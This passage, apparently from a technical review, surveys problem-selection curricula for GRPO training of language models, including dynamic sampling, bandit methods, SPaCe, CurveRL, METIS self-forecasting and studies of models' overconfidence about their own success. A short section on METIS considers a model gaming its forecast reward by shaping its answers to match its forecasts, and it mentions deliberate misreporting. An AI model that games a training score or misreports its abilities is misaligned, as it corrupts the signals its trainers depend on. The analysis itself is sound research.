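The size of the advantages also differs from their effect on the pass rate. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *CurveRL* that in very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation amounts to following the slope of the pass rate multiplied by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That factor is 2 for a half-solved problem and about 10 at a pass rate of 0.99 or 0.01, but the slope is usually small at those extremes. If the pass rate depended on a single parameter $s$ through the curve $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$, its slope would be $p(1-p)$, and the product would be $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 for a half-solved problem and about 0.1 at the extremes. Half-solved problems still teach the most, but by a smaller margin than the simple version suggests.

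A model can also improve on a problem that doesn't itself produce a strong signal. In experiments on software-engineering tasks, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) found that most of the improvement came from training on other problems. On tasks the model had never trained on, the average pass rate rose from 0.44 to 0.77, as much as on the training tasks. The best problems to train on are those that help most with other problems, which $p(1-p)$ doesn't measure.

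### A threshold with two edges

The 2010 rule has a single, rising cutoff, so the easiest examples enter first and normally stay. With GRPO, the easiest problems are among the first that training should skip, because a problem the model always solves has no reward variance. A rule that follows the frontier therefore has to drop easy problems as it adds harder ones.

The two methods also treat hard problems differently. Once the 2010 algorithm includes a hard example in training, it can fit the model to the correct output. GRPO uses the reference answer only to check what the model has produced, so it can't learn from a problem until at least one rollout is correct.

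Problems too hard for a model can make up a large part of a dataset. *SPEED-RL* (2025) took 1,000 problems from a widely used mathematics collection and sampled 50 answers to each. A 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved about 34% of them, and a 7-billion-parameter model never solved 25.8%. The models may still be able to solve some of these problems, since a model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail 50 times in a row about a third of the time. But in ordinary training with eight rollouts, nearly all of these problems would be wasted.

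### Sampling first and discarding later

The most direct way to stay on the frontier is to generate a group of rollouts for each problem and discard the groups that are all right or all wrong. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a training system from ByteDance and two universities, calls this dynamic sampling. It generates 16 rollouts per problem and keeps drawing new problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. Yu's team introduced the rule because the share of problems that the model always solved grew during training, leaving fewer useful groups in each fixed-size batch.

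They added it last, after four other changes to GRPO. The score of a 32-billion-parameter model, much larger than most in this research, then rose from 42% to 50% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), or from an average of 12.6 to 15 of the 30 problems. The model attempted each problem 32 times, which makes the scores fairly precise, but they report only one result per setting, so it is unclear how much two identical training runs would have differed.

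The drawback of dynamic sampling is that it discards rollouts. If only a quarter of groups are mixed, it has to generate four groups for each one it keeps. Yu and colleagues say that total training time hardly changed, partly because their system spent most of its generation time waiting for the longest answers anyway and partly because the model needed fewer steps. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (*Kalman Meets Curriculum*, 2026) report that dynamic sampling can take up to seven times as many rollouts as plain GRPO.

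*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises a different objection, that discarding unanimous groups confines training to a narrow band of medium problems. This seems only partly fair, because plain GRPO learns nothing about correctness from those groups either. Dynamic sampling replaces them with more of the mixed groups that would have counted anyway, but it does not recover the hard problems. *Reinforce-Ada* spends more rollouts on those problems. A problem with a pass rate of 0.02 produces a mixed group 15% of the time with eight rollouts and 73% with 64.

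Developers of the leading reasoning models have published little about how they choose problems. Yu and colleagues complained that these developers had concealed key training details in their reports, and released their own code and data in response. The 20%-to-80% filter that Lambert describes takes less compute than dynamic sampling because developers apply it only once, before training, but the resulting list of problems goes out of date as the model improves.

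### Bandits and predictors

A program can avoid most of the waste if it can guess which problems are on the frontier before it generates any answers. Researchers often treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide the coins between machines that have paid well and machines that might pay better. In training, each arm is a problem or a group of problems, and the payout is the learning signal from training on it. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, point out that the comparison is imperfect, because training on one problem changes how much the model can learn from that problem and similar ones. They also conclude that choosing by difficulty alone isn't enough for strong results on other tests, since it can leave out whole types of problem.

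Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC), which Chen, Lu and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses categories of problems, such as difficulty levels or puzzle types, as the arms of a bandit. The bandit's reward is the average absolute advantage. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this is 1 for a half-solved group and about 0.87 for a group with two correct rollouts out of eight. This is a better reward than closeness to a 50% average pass rate, because a category in which half the problems are trivial and half are impossible also averages 50%, but its advantages are all zero. SEC reuses the training rollouts, so it needs no extra ones. However, somebody has to define the categories, and the method can't pick out the useful problems within them.

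Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL), from Gao and colleagues, selects individual problems. According to *Actor-Curator* (2026), it trains a second model to predict the chance of success on each problem and favors those with a predicted chance near 50%. The second model reads each problem without answering it, which takes far less compute than generating eight solutions. However, its predictions must stay accurate as the first model changes, whereas METIS relies on the judgment of the model being trained. The second model can be small. The predictor in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) learned to rank problems by difficulty within a few steps, well before the first pass through the dataset was complete.

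Zhu and colleagues estimate each problem's pass rate from its past rollouts, without a second model, and track how uncertain each estimate is. After each training step, the uncertainty grows for all problems, and it grows more if the parameters moved further. When a problem comes up again, its new rollouts correct the estimate. The program then picks the problems with the highest $p(1-p)$, averaged over each problem's range of plausible pass rates. This averaging lets the program return to a problem that once looked impossible, because after many steps the plausible range extends to intermediate pass rates. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the method used 71% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling and performed about as well.

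All of these methods assume right-or-wrong rewards. *SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to open-ended tasks, where a language model grades each answer on several criteria and there is no pass rate. It measures how much the grades vary within each group of answers and gives more weight to the categories of data where they vary most.

### SPaCe: a bandit that prefers hard problems

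Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SPaCe*, combine a bandit with a drastic cut in the training data. Their program works as follows:

1. Represent the meaning of each problem as a list of numbers, using a separate language model, and add a difficulty rating to the list.
2. Sort the problems into fewer than ten clusters, so that those in a cluster are similar in both meaning and difficulty.
3. Keep ten problems from each cluster, each chosen to be as different as possible from the ones already picked. From 10,000 problems, at most 100 remain.
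4. At each training step, pick one cluster, train on a batch from it with GRPO, and record the share of correct answers.

To pick the cluster, the program uses Thompson sampling, a standard way of balancing the two demands on the gambler. Let $\bar r_k$ be the average share of correct answers in cluster $k$ over the $n_k$ times that the program has used it. For each cluster, the program draws a random number from a bell curve,

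$$\tilde\mu_k\sim\mathcal N\!\left(-\bar r_k,\ \frac{1}{n_k}\right),$$

and trains on the cluster with the highest draw. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to $n_k$ to avoid dividing by zero.) The minus sign gives harder clusters a higher average draw. The spread of the draws shrinks with use, from a standard deviation of 0.5 after four uses to 0.1 after 100.

If two clusters have success rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the easier one still has the higher draw about 29% of the time after four uses each, so the program keeps using both. After 100 uses each, this falls to about 0.2%, and training is almost entirely on the harder cluster.

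On its own, this rule would most favor a cluster that the model never solves, where GRPO has nothing to learn from, rather than one with a pass rate of one half. Do and colleagues therefore lower a cluster's average draw by a small constant if its success rate has stopped rising for several uses in a row. Whether that is enough depends on the constant, which would have to exceed 0.3 to make an impossible cluster less attractive than one with a success rate of 0.3. The recorded average also covers the whole run, so it lags behind a model that is improving quickly. Neither weakness seems to have done much harm in the run the paper illustrates. The program settled on two of seven clusters, in which the success rate rose from 20% to 40%, and rarely used one that stayed at about 70%.

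The results are good for so little data. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 78.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.4% before training and 71.6% after ordinary GRPO on all 10,000 problems. On AIME 2024 it solved six of the 30 problems on average, compared with three before training and 2.7 after ordinary GRPO. These are averages of three runs with a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, so the AIME result is much less certain than it looks in percentages. (The paper's text also gives a smaller gain over the untrained model than its table, 5.6 points instead of 10.)

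Much of the benefit seems to come from the small, varied set of problems rather than the bandit. When Do and colleagues kept all the problems in each cluster and let the same bandit choose among the clusters, the model scored 76.4% on MATH500 and solved 3.7 problems on AIME 2024. The bandit adds almost nothing to training time, but the method needs a difficulty rating for every problem in advance.

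### A head start on two models out of six

Selecting problems could make training faster, raise final accuracy, or let the model solve problems that it never solved in many tries before training. Many comparisons don't separate speed from final accuracy. For example, *Actor-Curator* ranks its own method above SEC and PCL by the best score each reached within 100 steps on a 3-billion-parameter model. A method that improves quickly and then stalls would do well on that measure.

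In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test so far. They gave every method the same budget of generated tokens, counting tokens in discarded groups, and wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before running each study. They trained six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems from the three hardest of the dataset's five difficulty levels. They measured accuracy when the budget ran out instead of picking the best checkpoint.

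Their filter follows PCL's rule. At each step it draws 24 candidate problems and predicts the pass rate of each from the model's internal state after the model has read the problem. The model then trains on the six problems with predicted pass rates closest to one half, plus two chosen at random from the rest.

The filter raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over 54 runs, and by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, over 60 runs. The other four models showed no significant gain. The two models that improved also did better on 1,543 test problems that no earlier study had used. The gains fell to 1.0 and 0.5 points when the time needed to score the candidates was counted.

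Several controls help explain where the gain comes from. Choosing eight of the same 24 candidates at random brought no gain, so the filter didn't help merely by moving through the dataset three times as fast. Filtering by the dataset's published difficulty levels also gained nothing on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, which suggests that difficulty has to be predicted for the specific model being trained. Dynamic sampling lost 1.8 points because the groups it discarded used up part of the token budget. The eight-point gain in *DAPO* came from a far larger model trained without a fixed token budget, so the two results don't directly conflict.

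The findings don't fit the usual argument from reward variance well. At the standard learning rate, the filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some settings, and not in those where the share rose most. The difficulty of the candidates for the model predicted accuracy gains better. The filter tended to help when their average predicted pass rate was below one half. In such a pool, the problems closest to one half are easier than average, so the filter moves training toward easier problems. It moves training toward harder ones when the pool's average is above one half.

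Singh and colleagues came up with this rule after seeing the first results, then tested it in six preregistered comparisons. Five agreed with it, but this is only limited support, because four of those five predictions were that the filter would not help, which was the more common outcome anyway. The two most direct tests are more convincing. They kept the model and problems the same but aimed the filter at a predicted pass rate of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points on one model and 1.0 on the other. For small models, the filter seems to work mainly by steering them away from problems that are too hard. The rule also fits the GSM8K experiment in which always choosing medium problems did no better than ordinary GRPO, since the average pass rate there was already 0.66 at the start.

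The filter mostly made training faster. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its lead peaked at 2.6 points before a fifth of the training budget was used, then shrank to 0.8. On both models that improved, the filter reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens. When the researchers doubled the budget on Qwen3-0.6B, the lead fell from 1.9 points to 0.5, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

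Even the head start can be had without selection. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO raised accuracy by 1.9 points and matched the filter. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, doubling the rate and then reducing it to zero came within half a point of the filter. Some of the gains other papers report for selection may therefore reflect a baseline that was learning too slowly. Saving a fifth of the tokens is still worthwhile in a long training run, but these tests give little reason to expect a more accurate model at the end.

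### Solving what the starting model never solved

Reach needs a different measure from accuracy. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb E_x\big[1-(1-p_x)^k\big],$$

where $p_x$ is the pass rate on problem $x$. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time adds almost nothing to pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, but has a 92% chance of being solved within 256 attempts. Training that lifts this problem from 1% to 50% improves accuracy a great deal and pass@256 very little. If training also makes the model's answers more alike, rare correct solutions to other problems can vanish and pass@256 can fall.

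GRPO doesn't directly help with problems the model never solves. Any improvement on them has to come from training on other problems, and the training signal is stronger for those the model already solves fairly often. *Don't Let Gains FADE* observes that the model learns easy problems fastest, which flattens the pass@k curve as $k$ grows, and proposes new weights under which the model learns problems of every difficulty equally fast.

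Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 percentage points, while training with a curriculum raised it by 9.8 points. The table shows how many of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME each model solved at least once in 256 attempts. These counts are converted from the published percentages and rounded to whole problems.

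| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30 | 31 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 16 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 22 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22 | 14 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 8 | 8 | 11 |

Across the five models, ordinary training left the total at 91, while the curriculum raised it to 126. But the effect of ordinary training varied widely by model. It doubled the reach of Qwen3-8B and cut that of the Llama model by a third.

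The curriculum selected problems and also supplied solutions to some of them. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per training problem to find out how many attempts the model needed. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to ten problems it had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten it had generally failed to solve within 256. After that, they ran GRPO on a range of difficulties chosen to suit the updated model. Twenty solutions per round is very little outside help, but it gives the model correct answers to problems it never gets right, which GRPO can't do. The comparison with ordinary training doesn't separate the effect of these solutions from that of selection.

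Some of the starting scores also look too low. Qwen3-8B solved only 20.3% of MATH500 in one attempt in this paper, while Do and colleagues measured 75.4% for Qwen3-0.6B, a model less than a tenth of the size. Test conditions, such as a limit on answer length, probably account for much of the gap. If so, the starting model may have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems under better conditions. The paper's separate count of unsolved problems also doesn't match its percentages. It lists 86 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, but the percentages imply 53.

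*CurveRL* offers cleaner evidence because its method uses no teacher and differs from the baselines only in how much weight each problem gets. Sun and colleagues compare a group's pass rate with those of the mixed groups in the previous ten batches. The weight is the share of those groups with the same pass rate, divided by the share with that pass rate or a lower one. If 30% of recent groups had one correct rollout out of eight, a new group with one correct rollout gets a weight of 0.3/0.3, or 1. If 10% had four correct and 60% had four or fewer, a half-solved group gets 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Among mixed groups, those with the fewest correct answers always get the highest weight, so the method favors the hardest problems at the frontier over half-solved ones.

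They trained two Qwen3 models and also tested MaxRL, an earlier method that weights the slope of each problem's pass rate by $1/p$. The table gives the average number of AIME 2025 problems solved, out of 30.

| Model and number of attempts | Before training | GRPO | MaxRL | CurveRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 1 attempt | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 64 attempts | 10.4 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 12.3 |
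| 4 billion parameters, 1 attempt | 2.1 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| 4 billion parameters, 64 attempts | 13.3 | 14.6 | 15.8 | 16.7 |

CurveRL and MaxRL differ by only about one problem on this test, but the pattern holds elsewhere. Averaged over five benchmarks, the larger model's pass@64 was 41.4% before training, 43.7% with GRPO, 48.7% with MaxRL and 53.4% with CurveRL. CurveRL also had slightly higher single-attempt accuracy than the other methods, so raising pass@64 didn't lower it.

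Pass@64 can rise simply because the model goes from solving some problems once in a thousand attempts to solving them once in fifty. A stricter test counts the problems the model never solves in a very large number of attempts. Sun and colleagues ran this test on the smaller model with 2,048 attempts per problem on two benchmarks, and CurveRL left fewer problems unsolved, especially on the harder benchmark. Since CurveRL ignores groups without a correct rollout, this improvement must have come from practice on other problems. But a correct answer among hundreds of attempts is weak evidence of sound reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one more than a fifth of the time.

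The harmful effect of aiming at a pass rate of 0.25 is compatible with the success of weighting hard problems more heavily. Singh and colleagues measured single-attempt accuracy after a short training run, and they changed which problems the model practiced on at all, whereas CurveRL still trains on every mixed group, including the easy ones. Selecting problems with pass rates near one half helps less when the model gets several attempts at each problem. In their experiments, the benefit on Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank as the number of attempts grew, although on Qwen3-0.6B it was still 0.9 points at eight attempts.

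## Self-judgement: a model that predicts what it will learn from

In most selection methods, a program chooses what the model practices, sometimes with the help of a second model, as in PCL. The model in training only solves problems and does not predict which ones would be useful.

A program can also choose training problems using the model's own predictions. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposed METIS, which has the model write a forecast of how much its results on a problem will vary. The program trains the model on the problems with the highest forecasts, then uses the results to teach it to forecast better. This could keep the selection up to date, because the model making the forecasts changes with every training step. But the forecasts also determine which results are available to correct them.

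### One step of METIS

METIS looks for problems with high reward variance, which peaks at 0.25 when half the rollouts are correct. In the mathematics experiments, each training step works as follows:

1. The program takes three examples from the previous step's problems, choosing those with measured variances closest to 0, 0.10 and 0.25.
2. It draws 2,048 candidate problems. For each one, it gives the model an explanation of reward variance, the three examples with their measured values, and the candidate.
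3. The model writes a short assessment and ends with one of eleven allowed values between 0 and 0.25.
4. The program selects the 256 candidates with the highest forecasts and trains on them with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem.
5. It scores the forecasts for those 256 problems against the variance of their rollouts, and uses the scores as rewards for the text of the forecasts.

With $\hat v$ for the forecast and $v$ for the measured variance, the score is

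$$R=1-\big(4(\hat v-v)\big)^2.$$

Suppose the model forecasts 0.15 and then gets four of eight answers right. The measured variance is 0.25, so the forecast is 0.10 too low and scores $1-0.4^2=0.84$. If the model forecasts 0.25 and then gets all eight answers wrong, the forecast scores 0, the lowest possible score.

Because the score uses squared error, the best forecast is the expected variance of the model's rollouts. For a problem with a true pass rate of one half, that is 0.219, since eight rollouts often don't split evenly. The best allowed forecast is therefore 0.20, which scores 0.967 on average. The maximum forecast, 0.25, scores 0.957, so the score barely penalizes a model that forecasts the maximum for every problem it solves half the time.

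The paper includes two of the model's assessments, and in both the prediction is better than the reasoning behind it. One candidate problem is to find how many real numbers $c$ satisfy $f(f(f(f(c))))=3$, where $f(x)=x^2-2x$. The model predicted a variance of 0.12, and the measured variance was 0.109, which means that either one or seven of the eight rollouts were correct. The model made this prediction by ranking the three examples by complexity and placing the candidate between them. This is flawed because a very complex problem that the model always fails has zero variance. The model also called one of the examples simple because its variance was zero, but zero variance could equally mean that the model never solved it. That example was a competition problem about repeatedly squaring the digit sum of $2^{1990}$.

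### Modest gains in accuracy

Zheng and colleagues compared METIS with ordinary GRPO and three other selection methods, on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 17,000 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over three runs. Minerva is a set of 272 quantitative problems.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Minerva | Average | Hours to best checkpoint |
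|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 17.2 | 10.4 | 64.1 | 18.6 | 27.6 | 11.9 |
| SEC | 15.1 | 9.4 | 63.5 | 17.6 | 26.4 | 8.4 |
| PCL | 18.4 | 11.4 | 65.1 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 13.8 |
| METIS | 20.4 | 9.3 | 64.8 | 20.6 | 28.8 | 10.6 |

METIS had the highest average, 1.2 points above ordinary GRPO, but the standard deviation across runs was 1.0 points for ordinary GRPO and 0.5 for METIS. With three runs, the gain over ordinary GRPO is somewhat uncertain, and the 0.6-point lead over PCL is much more so. Most of the gain came from AIME 2024 and Minerva, and METIS did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO on AIME 2025.

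The gains were somewhat larger outside mathematics. On programming problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 39.5 without a curriculum, 40.6 with PCL and 41.3 with METIS. In a test where a 4-billion-parameter model had to make a series of calls to software tools, METIS raised accuracy from 46.7 to 49.8, although it took 4.9 hours instead of 4.2.

METIS gave its largest speedup on Qwen3-8B-Base in mathematics, where it reached its best checkpoint in 15.3 hours, 2.1 times as fast as ordinary GRPO. On the 4-billion-parameter model it was only 1.1 times as fast. The forecasts add 3.9% to the time for each step.

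These speed figures are fragile because Zheng and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its average score on the same benchmarks they report. This inflates every method's accuracy, and when accuracy is nearly flat, chance can move the best checkpoint by hours. For METIS on the smaller model, the time to the best checkpoint had a standard deviation of 3.8 hours, about three times its lead over ordinary GRPO. A method also looks fast if it peaks early, even at low accuracy, as SEC did.

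The selected problems seem to follow the competence frontier. On the competition problems, which were very hard for the model at first, the average pass rate of the selected problems rose from near zero toward one half faster with METIS than with the other methods. On an easier dataset, the average with METIS first rose above one half, then fell as METIS moved to harder problems, while the other methods mostly kept shifting toward problems the model had mastered.

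METIS only works if the model can follow the instruction to forecast. Without the three examples in the prompt, 87.6% of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses contained no readable forecast, mostly because the model tried to solve the problem instead. With the examples, the figure fell to 0.3%. Qwen3-1.7B-Base kept solving the problems even with the examples and gave no readable forecast 93.5% of the time, so selection was close to random and METIS did about as well as ordinary GRPO.

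### High forecasts get tested, low ones don't

Zheng and colleagues did not directly test the incentives in METIS, so these incentives have to be inferred from its rules. For a problem the program has selected, the model gets the highest expected score by forecasting accurately. It gains nothing by exaggerating the variance or preferring easy problems.

The program scores only the selected problems. Suppose the model can solve a problem half the time but forecasts a variance of 0.02. The program rejects seven of every eight candidates, so it will probably reject this one and generate no rollouts that could reveal the mistake. If the model forecasts 0.25 for an impossible problem, the program generates eight failed rollouts, and the score of 0 makes such a forecast less likely. Similarly, a bank learns whether approved applicants repay their loans but not whether rejected applicants would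 have.

The three examples in the prompt have the same gap, because they come from the problems selected in the previous step. They can show the model that a promising problem was useless, but rarely that an unpromising one was useful.

The model may later correct a wrongly low forecast. The program draws new candidates at every step, so a rejected problem will usually come up again after the model has changed. The same parameters also produce every forecast, so training on selected problems may improve the forecasts for similar ones. Including a few randomly chosen problems in each batch, and scoring their forecasts as well, would be a more dependable safeguard. METIS does not do this, although Singh and colleagues' filter chose two of its eight problems at random.

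In the standard setup, the forecasting loss counts for 1% as much as the loss for solving problems. When Zheng and colleagues weighted the two equally, the forecasts collapsed toward 0.25 and average accuracy fell to 26.4%, below ordinary GRPO. Scoring only the highest forecasts may also explain this result. Training makes a forecast more likely when its score is above a running average of earlier scores. This average starts at zero, so almost every scored forecast is above it in the first steps. Since the scored forecasts are always the highest ones, a large weight would push all forecasts upward, whether or not they were accurate.

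Another concern is that the same model makes the forecast and produces the result. In principle, it could improve its score by making its answers match its forecasts, rather than by making better forecasts. METIS does little to encourage this, because the forecast score directly rewards only the text of the forecast, which the model doesn't see when it solves the problem. But training the model to forecast can still change its answers as a side effect, because both tasks use the same parameters. Deliberate misreporting is a separate risk.

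Even with perfectly accurate forecasts, METIS can select a problem from which the model learns nothing. If a model can only guess at a true-or-false question, its pass rate is one half and its variance is 0.25, the highest possible. METIS would correctly forecast that variance every time and keep selecting the question.

### What coverage can show

If wrongly low forecasts permanently excluded many problems, METIS would keep training on a small part of the dataset. Zheng and colleagues counted how many different problems each method selected during a full run.

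| Model and task | PCL | METIS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 39% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 46% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, code | 43% | 91% |

On the smaller Qwen model, METIS selected 15,072 of 17,152 problems at least once, while PCL selected 6,668. This is good evidence against the worst case, in which the model writes off most of the dataset early and never returns to it. (The counts for code are puzzling, because they refer to a pool of 7,168 problems, although the paper says that only 4,432 remained after filtering.)

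High coverage does not show that the forecasts are good. Random selection would eventually cover everything, and so would METIS if the model's forecasts were unreadable. Some of the coverage may come from ties, since 2,048 candidates share only eleven possible forecast values. PCL's predictions can take any value, so it has fewer ties and may return to the same problems more often. The counts also treat a problem as covered after a single use. They don't show whether METIS selected it when the model could learn from it, or whether the problems it never selected were hopeless.

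A stronger test would be to randomly sample rejected problems, generate rollouts for them and compare the results with the forecasts. This would take little compute if done every few hundred steps, and would directly measure how many useful problems the model was rejecting.

### Forecasting is not the same as choosing

METIS asks the model for a number that a program can check, rather than asking it to choose its practice problems. This seems important because some models choose poorly when left to themselves. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models a game of discovering the recipes for six potions. In each of 144 rounds, the model chose a potion and guessed its ingredients. A surprise test then covered all six potions and two new ones.

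GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose the simpler, two-ingredient potions more often than the 175 people who played the same game. Most of the models were also more likely than people to pick the same potion again. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during practice, but their accuracy dropped sharply in the test because they had mostly repeated recipes they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro practiced more widely and scored almost perfectly on the six original potions.

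The models learned only from the record of earlier rounds in the prompt, not through training. The players also didn't know that a test was coming, so repeating a successful recipe was reasonable. The result is still a warning for self-paced learning, because a model that picks its own practice problems without a reward for learning may settle on those it can already solve.

### Forecasts of success run high

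Most research on self-judgement asks models how likely they are to succeed, not how much their results will vary. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they could solve. The Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

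Leading models have made similar errors on longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 100 difficult software-engineering tasks. Each model reviewed its own finished solutions and estimated their chance of success. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% when the true success rate was 35%, Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% when it was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when it was 27%.

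Estimates made before starting were also poor at separating success from failure. In a random pair of one solved and one failed task, the solved task had the higher estimate 62% of the time for GPT-5.2-Codex, 64% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% for Gemini 3 Pro. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish between tasks.

Small models, which researchers use for most self-paced training, seem to be worse at predicting their own success. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared models' forecasts on tasks carried out by typing computer commands. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, compared with 38 points for Qwen3.5-9B. Tmax-9B, a version of the Qwen model with further training on such tasks, overestimated by 22 points. It was less overconfident mainly because it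 had become better at the tasks. Its success rate was 55%, up from the Qwen model's 42%, while its average forecast fell only slightly, from 80% to about 77%.

How overconfidence affects a selection rule depends on what the model forecasts. If a model overestimates the variance of every problem by the same amount, METIS still ranks the problems correctly. But if the model forecasts pass rates and the rule selects problems near 50%, overestimating them all equally shifts the selection toward harder problems. If the model overestimates every pass rate by 40 points, the problems it forecasts at 50% have a true pass rate of 10%, and many groups of eight rollouts will contain no correct answer.

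### Can experience correct the forecasts?

METIS tries to improve forecasts both by showing the model recent results and by training it on the score. Showing results in the prompt may have a limited effect on its own. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time. The model could decline a contract or attempt it, earning a dollar for success and losing one for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half, and kept all earlier results in the prompt.

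Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made almost no profit. The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and most became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve. Seeing recent failures can make a model more cautious in general without helping it rank problems, and METIS depends on that ranking.

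Training on the forecasts can correct overconfidence more thoroughly. *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* (Kim, Jang and Yang, 2025), which came before METIS, introduced MAPR, a method that trains a model to predict its own pass rate. For each problem, the model sampled 16 solutions and made eight separate sets of predictions, which also covered the length of a correct solution and the mathematical ideas it would need. A model trained with ordinary GRPO kept predicting pass rates above 0.8, although its true rate was much lower. With MAPR, the predictions fell sharply over the first 80 steps and then matched the true rate closely.

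The basic version of MAPR doesn't select problems, so its low forecasts still get tested. It raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 42.5% to 49.5% on Qwen3-4B-Base and from 51.2% to 55.7% on Qwen3-8B-Base. Practice at forecasting may therefore help a model solve problems even when it doesn't choose which ones to train on. The forecasts took up 15.5% of the generated tokens.

A faster version starts to skip problems at step 80, once the forecasts have become more accurate. It skips a problem only when the eight predicted pass rates average 0 or 1 and closely agree. This is more cautious than METIS, which rejects most candidates from the first step. However, Kim and colleagues do not recheck skipped problems because that would take too much compute, so the method does not correct forecasts that are confident but wrong.

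### Does the judge have to be the same model?

The main argument for METIS is that the model in training is best placed to judge its own abilities. Zheng and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base by having a separate model, which started as an identical copy, make the forecasts instead.

| Judge | Trained on its forecasts | Not trained on its forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 28.8 | 28.4 |
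| A separate copy | 27.3 | 26.9 |

The model in training made clearly better forecasts than the copy, even without being trained on them. This doesn't show that it had private knowledge of its own abilities, because it had also practiced mathematics, unlike the copy, and may simply have become better at assessing mathematics problems.

Other evidence favors the simpler explanation. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two large models to predict which questions from a general-knowledge test Llama3-70B would answer correctly. Llama3-70B predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted them with 78.2%. A record of past results helped more. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the results of eight models made better predictions than separate models trained on each model's results alone. This supports METIS's use of recent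 results but suggests that another model could use them just as well.

In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues asked whether a model's own internal state predicts its success on a question better than another model's does. They trained simple predictors on the internal states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, recorded just after each model had read a question. Because models often succeed and fail on the same questions, the researchers tested the predictors on questions where one model was right and another wrong. A model's own state was the better predictor for factual questions, but it had no consistent advantage in mathematics, the subject of most of the METIS experiments.

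Putting the judge inside the model doesn't always help, either. When Zheng and colleagues attached PCL's predictor to the model in training instead of to a separate model, average accuracy fell from 28.2% to 26.6%. They suggest that forecasts written as text interfere less with learning to solve problems than a component trained to output a number. Researchers could test whether self-knowledge matters by having a different model judge the problems, one that matches the trained model's current skill in mathematics. If it selected problems equally well, METIS's advantage would come from keeping the judge's skills up to date, not from self-judgement.

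## Self-confirmation: when the model's answers become its labels

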